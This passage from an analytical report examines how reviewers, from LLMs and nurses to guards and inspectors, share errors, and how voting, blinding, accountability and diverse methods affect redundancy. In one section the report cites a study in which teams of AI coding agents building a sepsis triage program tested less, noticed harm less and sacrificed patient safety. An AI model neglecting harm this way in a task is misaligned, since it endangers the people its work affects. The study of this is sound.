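In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models, though older ones, such as the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series. They measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

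These rates apply only to questions that both models get wrong. In the running example, both reviewers miss 100 items. If each item had four possible answers, the reviewers would give the same wrong answer on about 60 of them at the first leaderboard's rate, compared with 33 if their mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong answers.

Models from the same company or built on the same base model agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a team that chose both for variety would in effect have one reviewer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

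If error correlation rises with accuracy, better reviewers improve a consensus layer less than they would if their errors were independent. Under independence, lowering each reviewer's error rate from 10% to 5% would cut agreed errors to a quarter. With ρ fixed at 0.25, they fall from 325 to 144 per 10,000 items, and if ρ rises to 0.4, they fall only to 215. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but a larger share of the remaining errors goes undetected because both reviewers make them.

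Errors also overlapped in a more recent panel. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between 2024 and 2026 on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

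Weak members probably lowered the vote's accuracy, since the worst model got only 57.7% right, but they can't be the main reason. The average model was right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 15 independent voters of that quality would be wrong on only about 2% of questions. The vote made over a third fewer errors than the average model. That is the fairer comparison for a team that can't tell which model is best because it has no answer key.

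There were five questions that all 15 models missed. One asked about a resolution the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. So even some unanimous failures may be due more to the questions than to the models.

### When the whole panel is wrong

No vote or weighting scheme can recover the right answer to an item that every member gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how common such items are among 67 models from 21 providers. The panel dates from June 2026 and ranges from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open-weight models. On 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics questions (5.2%), every model was wrong. Because there were so few such questions, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. On a harder set of 298 mathematics questions, there were 13 that every model got wrong.

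Some of these events may not be shared mistakes. A wrong answer key, or a grader that fails to recognize a correct answer, would make every model look wrong on the same question. The best model in the panel scored only 83.6% on the first set, which is surprisingly low for mid-2026. Chen had already replaced one grader because its estimate of a model's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points. The 5.2% is therefore better read as the failure rate of the whole system of models, questions and grader.

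Measured overlap depends heavily on the question format. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. In multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they were all wrong on ten of the questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, but a single lucky guess doesn't change a majority vote. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide a blind spot that most of the panel shares.

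Correlations between pairs of models are easier to measure than the all-wrong rate, but they can lead to underestimates of it in large panels. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to those correlations, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.1% of the first set. The observed rate was 2.5 times as high. The prediction matched the observed rate for two models, but the gap widened steadily as the panel grew.

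Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the reviewers are wrong together, so a better model would not solve the problem. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 items and each pair shares 325 errors, which again makes ρ equal to 0.25. Let t be the number of items that all three get wrong. Each pair then shares 325 − t errors that the third reviewer avoids, and each reviewer makes 350 + t errors alone. None of these counts is negative for any t between 0 and 325, so every value in that range is possible.

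| | Lowest possible overlap of all three | Hard and easy items | Highest possible overlap of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shared by each pair | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 168 | 325 |
| Majority of three wrong | 975 | 640 | 325 |

A layer that requires all three reviewers to agree could pass no errors or 325 of them. A majority vote could make almost as many errors as a single reviewer, or only a third as many. Comparing reviewers two at a time can't distinguish these panels. Chen states the general result for any panel of three or more, and notes that the mathematics is classical. The only way to learn how often all the reviewers are wrong together is to count those cases on questions with known answers.

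### Redundancy that worked

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils the result. The voters were all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

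The researchers asked for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. For every move they collected answers until one answer led every other by three votes. If votes are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of k votes raises the odds to the power k:

odds after a lead of k = (odds for a single vote)ᵏ.

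In the running example, a lead of three turns odds of 9 to 1 into 729 to 1, which leaves about 14 errors in 10,000 items. This takes 3.7 votes per item on average, while a fixed panel of five leaves 86 errors. The rule is efficient because it uses extra votes only on items where the answers differ. At an error rate of one in 1,000, which is roughly what the model achieved on its shorter answers, the odds become about a billion to one. The expected number of errors in a million moves would then be 0.001.

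The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, but the errors in its individual votes were not perfectly independent. With lenient handling of answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this overlap by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model had become confused. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs had no errors in common.

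This was only one puzzle, and the researchers supplied its known solution in every request. The case is still important because the voters were nearly as alike as voters can be. Their mistakes were mostly one-off slips, so another answer from the same model usually corrected them. Asking the same model again works less well on harder questions. When Chen asked the best model in a panel the same questions repeatedly, the correlation between its errors was 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Votes among three different models were right about 2.7 percentage points more often than votes among three answers from that one model.

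Quantum computing offers a similar success with a clearer limit. A repetition code protects one bit of information by spreading it over a row of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and correcting the minority that flip. In 2024, Google Quantum AI reported in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* that errors fell rapidly as such codes grew, until rare bursts that disturbed many qubits at once limited performance. The codes had up to 29 data qubits, and the bursts occurred about once an hour, or once every three billion correction cycles.

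Chen uses a simple formula for this kind of floor. If everything fails at once with probability π, and otherwise each of m parts fails independently with probability α, all of them fail together with probability

π + (1−π)αᵐ.

Adding parts reduces only the second term. Quantum bursts are rare enough that redundancy can remove a great many errors before π limits further improvement. In the mathematics panel, the corresponding floor may be several percent. Bursts are also temporary, whereas a model that misinterprets a question will probably do so again.

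### What separates the successes from the failures

The panels with known voting results differ widely in how many of the average member's errors the vote removed.

| Panel | Average member's error rate | Vote's error rate | Errors removed | Most members wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson: student programs tested in 1984, votes of three | 0.070% | 0.004% | 95% | 8 of 27 |
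| Ron and colleagues: programs by 2026 coding agents, votes of three | 0.039% | 0.013% | 66% | At most 21 of 48 |
| Manrique and colleagues: 15 models from 2024–2026, Colombian law | 25% | 15.7% | 38% | 15 of 15 |
| Kohli: nine models from 2024–2025, MNLI | 32% | 28.0% | 14% | 9 of 9 |

The comparison favors the programs, which had to pass an acceptance test before they could vote. But the last column points to a more basic difference between the programs and the language models. On every input, the programs that failed were a minority of those available, so a larger vote would have outnumbered them. A vote of all 48 agent-written programs would never have failed. On some items, however, all the language models were wrong, and on others most were. On 27 of the 305 legal questions, at most three of the 15 models were right. On such items, adding more voters of the same kind would only make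 the wrong answer more certain to win.

The million-move puzzle is like the programs in this respect. Meyerson and colleagues say that their method needs steps small enough that a right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. This was possible because the puzzle divides into moves that are all about equally easy. Nobody can divide the question of whether one sentence implies another into steps like these, and if most models misread the sentence, the vote will be wrong.

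A team can look for recurring errors by asking one reviewer the same questions, with known answers, several times. Repeated votes can remove errors that appear only sometimes, but removing errors that appear every time requires a reviewer who doesn't make them.

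## How one reviewer's work changes another's

The way a team organizes its checking can also make reviewers share errors. Two people who would make different mistakes on their own will make the same ones if the second accepts whatever the first wrote. This is most likely when the second reviewer sees the earlier answer and trusts whoever gave it. A first reviewer may also take less care because someone else will check the work, or both reviewers may rely on the same faulty record. A team can change its procedure even when it can't make the items easier.

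In the running example, suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's answers and copies one in seven without checking the items. The first reviewer is wrong on 1,000 items. The second copies about 143 of those mistakes, judges the other 857 items independently and gets about 86 wrong. That leaves 229 agreed errors instead of 100, while conflicts fall from 1,800 to 1,543. The second reviewer's error rate stays at 10%, because the copied answers are wrong as often as the reviewer's own would have been.

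### Formulas from nuclear safety

Engineers have used this kind of calculation for more than forty years to estimate how often nuclear plant staff will make several mistakes in a row. The formulas come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), which defines five levels of dependence between two tasks and gives a formula at each level for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) reproduce the formulas from the 1983 edition in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, p is the chance that the second task fails if it is independent of the first, and the last two columns apply each level to the running example.

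| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails too | Share of answers copied | Agreed errors | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | None | 100 | 1,800 |
| Low | (1+19p)/20 | 1 in 20 | 145 | 1,710 |
| Moderate | (1+6p)/7 | 1 in 7 | 229 | 1,543 |
| High | (1+p)/2 | 1 in 2 | 550 | 900 |
| Complete | 1 | All | 1,000 | 0 |

Yang and Park show that all five are versions of one formula,

a + (1−a)p,

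where a is the *degree of dependence*. In the running example it is the share of answers that the second reviewer copies. It has the same effect on agreed errors as the error correlation ρ, so the earlier set of hard and easy items, with ρ at 0.25, falls between moderate and high dependence even though nobody copies anything. The two causes can also combine. If reviewers of those items copy one answer in seven, the number of agreed errors rises from 325 to about 421.

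When errors are rare, even low dependence between reviewers greatly increases the share of errors that a second check misses. If each reviewer is wrong on one item in 1,000, an independent second check misses 0.1% of the first reviewer's errors. With low dependence, it misses 5.1%, about 51 times as many. At this level of dependence, a second reviewer can't remove more than 95% of the first reviewer's errors, however good they are.

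The values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are based on judgment. According to Yang and Park, they never had a documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. To choose a level, an analyst also has to judge how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a newer model of how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action.

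Yang and Park estimated the degree of dependence from mistakes student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate came from at most 16 students and only one or two joint failures. Yang and Park also assumed that an action independent of the earlier one would fail 0.1% of the time. If the true figure for these students were 10%, the lowest estimate would drop from 20% to 11%. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, so the study did not test one person checking another's work.

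The formulas are therefore better for testing a plan than for predicting its results. In the running example, a team that needs fewer than 200 agreed errors can use them to see that it could accept low but not moderate dependence.

### Double-checking medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm details such as the drug and dose before a patient receives certain medicines. The check is *independent* if the second nurse works these out alone, and *primed* if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose.

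Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers noted what kind of check the nurses made, and a reviewer who didn't know this compared the doses with the patients' medical records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses made a primed check on 3,296 of these (92.5%) and an independent one on 36 (1%).

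Where policy required double-checks, they had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses skipped or did not finish only 231 of the required checks, so the comparison group was small.

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did, with an interval from 5% to 46%. The nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful. A nurse who asks because something looks odd may also get more attention from a colleague than one who asks because the rules require it. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It is better evidence that a rule requiring two nurses seldom produces two separate judgments. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes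 on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Earlier research had not settled the matter either. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

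The largest trial in the review dates from 1992 and covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so about 71% of the errors remained with a second nurse. If that nurse had a chance to catch every error, the degree of dependence was about 70%, which is above the handbook's high level. This estimate is rough because the researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and because error rates fell on every ward during the trial.

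Koyama and colleagues also describe a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Nurses caught both errors more often when policy called for a double-check, but most still missed the wrong dose. With a double-check policy, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% with a single-check policy. However, the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy.

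Other simulations help explain why. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double-checks caught none of the 29 errors that had not yet reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. So some second checks fail because people look at the mistake and accept it, and others because staff skip most of the steps.

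The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agreed that good studies are scarce but defended selective use of independent checks. That seems reasonable, because most of the disappointing evidence concerns checks that were primed or of an unknown kind. But independence is hard to maintain on a busy ward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available second nurse were all obstacles. They also noted that few randomized trials of double-checking exist. Until there are more, a hospital has better grounds for reserving independent checks for its riskiest drugs than for requiring a quick second look at everything.

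### Hiding the first answer

*Blinding* means hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. It prevents copying but not other causes of shared error. Double data entry is usually blind, yet about half the errors survived it in the pooled studies described at the start, roughly what high dependence would produce. Bad reconciliation may be partly to blame, but blind typists also read the same handwriting, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

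To isolate the effect of blinding, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only what the second reviewer sees. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) came close to this with two experiments using imitation mammograms. Volunteers searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

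In the blind experiment, people in pairs searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Two team members together found 71%, slightly more than the 64% or so expected from two independent people who each find 40%. There was no sign of *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group.

In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were scripted. They were all correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. On the unmarked images at the end, the pairs together found 67% of the targets, compared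 with 70% on the same images in the blind experiment.

Blinding therefore made little difference to what the pairs found. But the scripted partner never marked a wrong spot, so the experiment could not show whether a second inspector would accept a false mark. It mainly tested how hard inspectors worked, and copying a wrong answer may be the greater danger in a consensus layer.

Cymek summarizes other experiments in which loafing was clearer. When people had to check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, second inspectors checked much less if they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not if they couldn't. In a study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had gone first, but not if the first person was less reliable. When a partner had found only 66% of the flaws, inspectors who had been told that the partner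 was highly experienced did as well as those who hadn't. The first reviewer's reputation seems to matter less than what the second reviewer sees of the first one's work.

People may relax in the same way after a machine's check. According to Gizmodo, participants in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) found fewer defects on circuit boards after hearing that a competent robot had already inspected the boards.

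The more accurate the first layer is, the less reason reviewers in the second layer have to check carefully. When most of the first layer's answers are correct, they are tempted to copy them all, including the few that are wrong. Reviewers probably also copy more when they are unsure, and the first reviewer is most likely to be wrong on those same items. If so, the formulas underestimate the harm from copying, because they assume that people copy right and wrong answers equally often.

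Blinding is easy when a computer distributes the work, and hiding the first answer from the second reviewer prevents copying. The second reviewer then has to judge each item from scratch, which takes longer than confirming an answer, and more conflicts will reach the adjudicator. Cymek cites a mammography study in which blind second readings found slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. For most consensus layers, blinding is worth these drawbacks because a conflict reveals a possible error that would go unnoticed if the reviewers agreed.

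### Whether more checkers can make things worse

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding people can leave a system less secure than before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire, and Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, summarizes the three reasons:

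- **Common-mode errors.** A single fault can defeat all the backups at once. An extra aircraft engine protects against engine failure but also adds one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard could turn out to be working for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People do less when they believe that others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take greater risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

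Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepting that guards affect one another but showing how strongly the conclusion depends on the numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if they otherwise act independently.

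| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, but with the mildest form of shirking, more guards keep helping. Bunn thought a multiplier more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and presumably would not if six guards were useless. Guards can also make one another more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A larger force also makes it easier to require that nobody works alone, which limits what one traitor can do.

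Bunn mainly argued that nobody had measured how effectiveness changes with the number of guards, although mock attacks could provide some data. Among the other replies Ghaffarzadegan lists, Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe. Apostolakis doubted that guards count as redundant parts, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, and Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the dangers. Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation found that infiltration could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made this problem worse, but overcompensation alone didn't cause it. Because the simulation's results follow from its assumptions, they don't supply the data Bunn asked for.

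Reviewers would have to shirk severely before adding a second one did more harm than good. Suppose each of two reviewers relies on the other and errs on 20% of items instead of 10%. If their errors are independent, the layer passes 400 agreed errors, four times as many as planned but still fewer than the 1,000 that one careful reviewer would make. Each reviewer's error rate would have to exceed about 32% for the pair to pass more errors than one careful reviewer. However, the adjudicator would have to resolve 3,200 conflicts instead of 1,800.

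Faults that reviewers share are a more serious concern than shirking alone. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspected that the mistake went unnoticed partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but if the reviewers all relied on the same drawings or never tested the switches, a smaller group would probably have missed the mistake too.

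Cymek's work also offers little evidence that first reviewers take less care because a second check will follow, so reduced care seems to be mainly a concern with second reviewers. First inspectors who knew that their partner would see their marks searched somewhat longer than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an earlier study of material testing that Cymek describes, first inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone.

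### Making someone responsible

People may work harder if they know that someone will look at their individual results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected no individual feedback, each did fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, each partner performed about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

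A 25% drop by itself would not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If two people miss failures independently, they will still find more than one person working alone, unless that person finds nearly 90% of the failures. So the partners may also have skipped the same checks, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain. A lack of individual assessment does not always reduce effort, either. Cymek told the pairs in the blind experiment that only their combined performance would count, and they worked as hard as anyone else.

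AI agents can also neglect problems outside their own part of a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Each team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both on these data.

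Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the two weakest models. When the task was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so the gap doesn't reliably grow or shrink as models get stronger.

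On the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix what they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Another Claude model identified the behaviors from transcripts. It also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. For the news recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

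These agents divided a job into parts instead of judging the same items, so their results don't measure how well a consensus layer works. The results are more relevant to the steps around it, such as merging files or passing on conflicts, where each person may assume that someone else has checked the whole.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. The safety lead was less consistent without the specification,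 and all the models came from one company. Still, naming one person to check the final result is easy, and it seems to work better than telling everyone they are responsible.

### Separate records

Blinding and responsibility can't help if the source document is wrong and misleads every reader. A second reviewer can find the resulting errors only by checking other information, such as the original laboratory report instead of a typed summary.

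The evidence for using separate sources is limited. In Yang and Park's study, dependence was about 26 points lower when two actions used different parts of the control display, but using different pages of the written procedure made no clear difference. Koyama and colleagues describe a poor-quality study of 12 rural hospitals in which nine of ten medication errors reached the patient despite double-checks, compared with four of 12 errors where nurses scanned bar codes. Scanning may have done better because a bar code identifies the drug without relying on anyone to read the label correctly, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

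The case for separate records therefore rests mostly on logic. Checking the original records for every item may cost too much, so a team could check a sample to see how often the records differ.

### Planted errors

People often miss things they rarely find, which Cymek calls the *low-prevalence effect*. This also affects reviewers who are shown the first layer's answers, because only 100 of the 8,200 agreed answers, or one in 82, are wrong. Airports counter the effect by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see, so that threats appear more often. A review team could similarly insert deliberately wrong answers. Blind reviewers need this less, because they judge the item itself rather than look for someone else's rare mistake.

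The planted answers should look like ordinary work. Bunn points out that guards always know when a mock attack is happening, so they may stop shirking during the test and start again afterwards. The team also needs a reliable way to remove the planted answers before anyone uses the results.

Planted errors can also measure how much reviewers copy. The team would show a reviewer some items with a wrong answer attached and similar items with no answer, choosing at random which items get one. Suppose the reviewer gives that wrong answer on 28% of the first set and 10% of the second. Rearranging the formula for dependence gives

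a = (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 20%,

so the reviewer behaves like someone who copies one answer in five. In the running example, that would leave 280 agreed errors instead of 100. A few dozen planted items would detect only heavy copying, and separating 5% from zero would take thousands. If the test does find heavy copying, the simplest response is to hide the first answer.

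## Choosing a second layer that fails differently, and when to stop adding layers

Hiding the first answer stops reviewers from copying it, but it doesn't change which items they find hard. In the example with 1,000 hard items and 9,000 easy ones, two reviewers share 325 errors, and a second pair of the same kind misses 92 of these even if nobody copies anything. To catch most of the 92, a team needs reviewers who find different items hard.

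### Two kinds of reviewer

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by different methods. An item's difficulty now depends on the method. Let θ_A be the chance that a reviewer of kind A gets an item wrong, and θ_B the chance that a reviewer of kind B does. On any one item the two err independently, so both are wrong with probability θ_A × θ_B. Averaging over all the items gives

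P(both wrong) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is the product of the two error rates, which is how often both reviewers would be wrong if their errors were independent. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for one kind of reviewer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two different kinds of reviewer can therefore share fewer errors than independent reviewers would. When both reviewers are of the same kind, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative.

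Suppose kind B also finds 1,000 items hard, none of which are hard for kind A. Each kind is still wrong on 55% of its own hard items and 5% of everything else. If one reviewer of each kind checks every item, both will be wrong on 55 of the 2,000 items that are hard for either kind and on 20 of the other 8,000, or 75 in all.

| Reviewers, all of whom must agree | Agreed errors | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
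| Two of one kind | 325 | 1,350 |
| Two with independent errors | 100 | 1,800 |
| One of each kind | 75 | 1,850 |
| Four of one kind | 92 | 2,537 |
| Four with independent errors | 1 | 3,438 |
| Two of each kind | 2 | 3,117 |

A second pair of reviewers of a different kind catches more than 99% of the first pair's shared errors, because most of the items behind those errors are easy for the second pair. But the adjudicator gets 580 more conflicts than with four reviewers of one kind, because the new pair has 1,000 hard items of its own.

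This result holds only if no item is hard for both kinds of reviewer. If 100 items are hard for both, as chance alone would produce, a reviewer of one kind and a reviewer of the other share exactly 100 errors and look independent. But two reviewers of each kind then leave 11 errors instead of two, nine of them on those 100 items. If half of the hard items are hard for both kinds, two reviewers of each kind leave 47 errors.

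Negative covariance may be rare in practice. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of real programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for those in another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project.

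A mixed pair of reviewers can be better than two of the same kind. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[θ_Aθ_B] is at most √(E[θ_A²] × E[θ_B²]). So if two reviewers of kind A would share as many errors as two of kind B, one of each will share no more than that, and fewer if the kinds differ at all. For larger panels that fail only when every member fails, Littlewood and Miller show that spreading the members evenly over the available kinds is best, other things being equal. With five reviewers and three kinds, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1.

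Mixing different kinds of reviewers can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose 1,500 items fall into three groups of 500, and a different two of three kinds of reviewer misjudge each group. Each kind is wrong on 1,000 items, but a majority vote with one reviewer of each kind is wrong on all 1,500. Three identical reviewers would be wrong on only 1,000. Requiring all three kinds to agree would pass none of these errors, so variety is safer in a consensus layer than in a majority vote.

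### Reading the code and running it

The same model applies to methods of finding faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists planted 16 faults in two simulated programs, based on mistakes they had seen at real contractors. They trained some computer science students to read the code and others to run tests, then analyzed the results of 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

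The average checker missed 43% of the faults and the average tester missed 48%, but they missed different ones. For example, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what pairs would miss.

| Pair | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| Two code checkers | 24.4% |
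| One of each, if independent | 20.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

Replacing one of the two checkers with a tester reduces missed faults by more than a fifth, although testing is the weaker method. The covariance was slightly positive for one program and negative for the other, and the mixed pair did best on both. Sixteen faults are too few to show that checking and testing generally do better than independent methods, but they are better evidence that a team shouldn't choose its second method by accuracy alone.

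Reading software and running it also fail differently when AI does the work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that tests show how code behaves in its real environment but can be brittle or fail to distinguish between candidate programs. Reviews that only read the code are easier to set up, but their verdicts can depend on its style instead of whether it works. A test will catch a crash in a program that looks convincing to a reader, while a careful reader might notice a fault that the test misses because it omits an unusual input.

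### Real and superficial variety

A useful way to choose a second layer is to ask what would make the first one wrong and whether the same thing would make the second one wrong. Two typists reading the same smudged 7 could both misread it, even if they use different software. Adding up the column and comparing the result with the printed total could expose the mistake, as could asking the person who filled in the form.

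Engineers follow this principle when they give an aircraft instruments that measure speed or altitude in physically different ways. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues call this *functional diversity* and warn that it doesn't guarantee independent failures. Different sensors reduce the chance that one physical problem affects both, but the programmers who write the software for the two signals may still find the same situations hard to handle.

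The second reviewer can sometimes be the same person or model that wrote the answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a language model can catch its own mistakes. A separate check can concentrate on one claim, look up a source, recompute a figure or compare several contradictory earlier answers. Each of these gives the model information or a task that it didn't have when it wrote the answer. If it only rereads the answer, it will probably find the same errors plausible.

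Rewording a task often adds variety without changing the errors much. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this on 50 olympiad-level problems from AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted majority vote chose the answer. In some runs, a few of the eight attempts had instructions to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Three such mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 over 21 runs in which every attempt had the same instructions.

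Those runs ranged from 34 to 42, so one run of each mixture can't show a small benefit or harm. The scores therefore don't establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diverse prompts made results worse. But a large benefit would have shown up, and none did. The eight attempts already varied through random sampling, and the alternative strategies were no better when all eight attempts used them. A smaller model from the same family averaged 31.0 with eight attempts, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of prompt.

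Switching programming languages is a similarly superficial change. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures that AI-written programs shared to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the specification stays the same whether the program is written in Rust or Python.

Even so, small changes can work when an error depends on temporary conditions. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because the second copy was usually in a different state when the first one failed. When researchers reran Knight and Leveson's faulty programs on slightly altered inputs, the chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

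### Does a different model count as a different kind?

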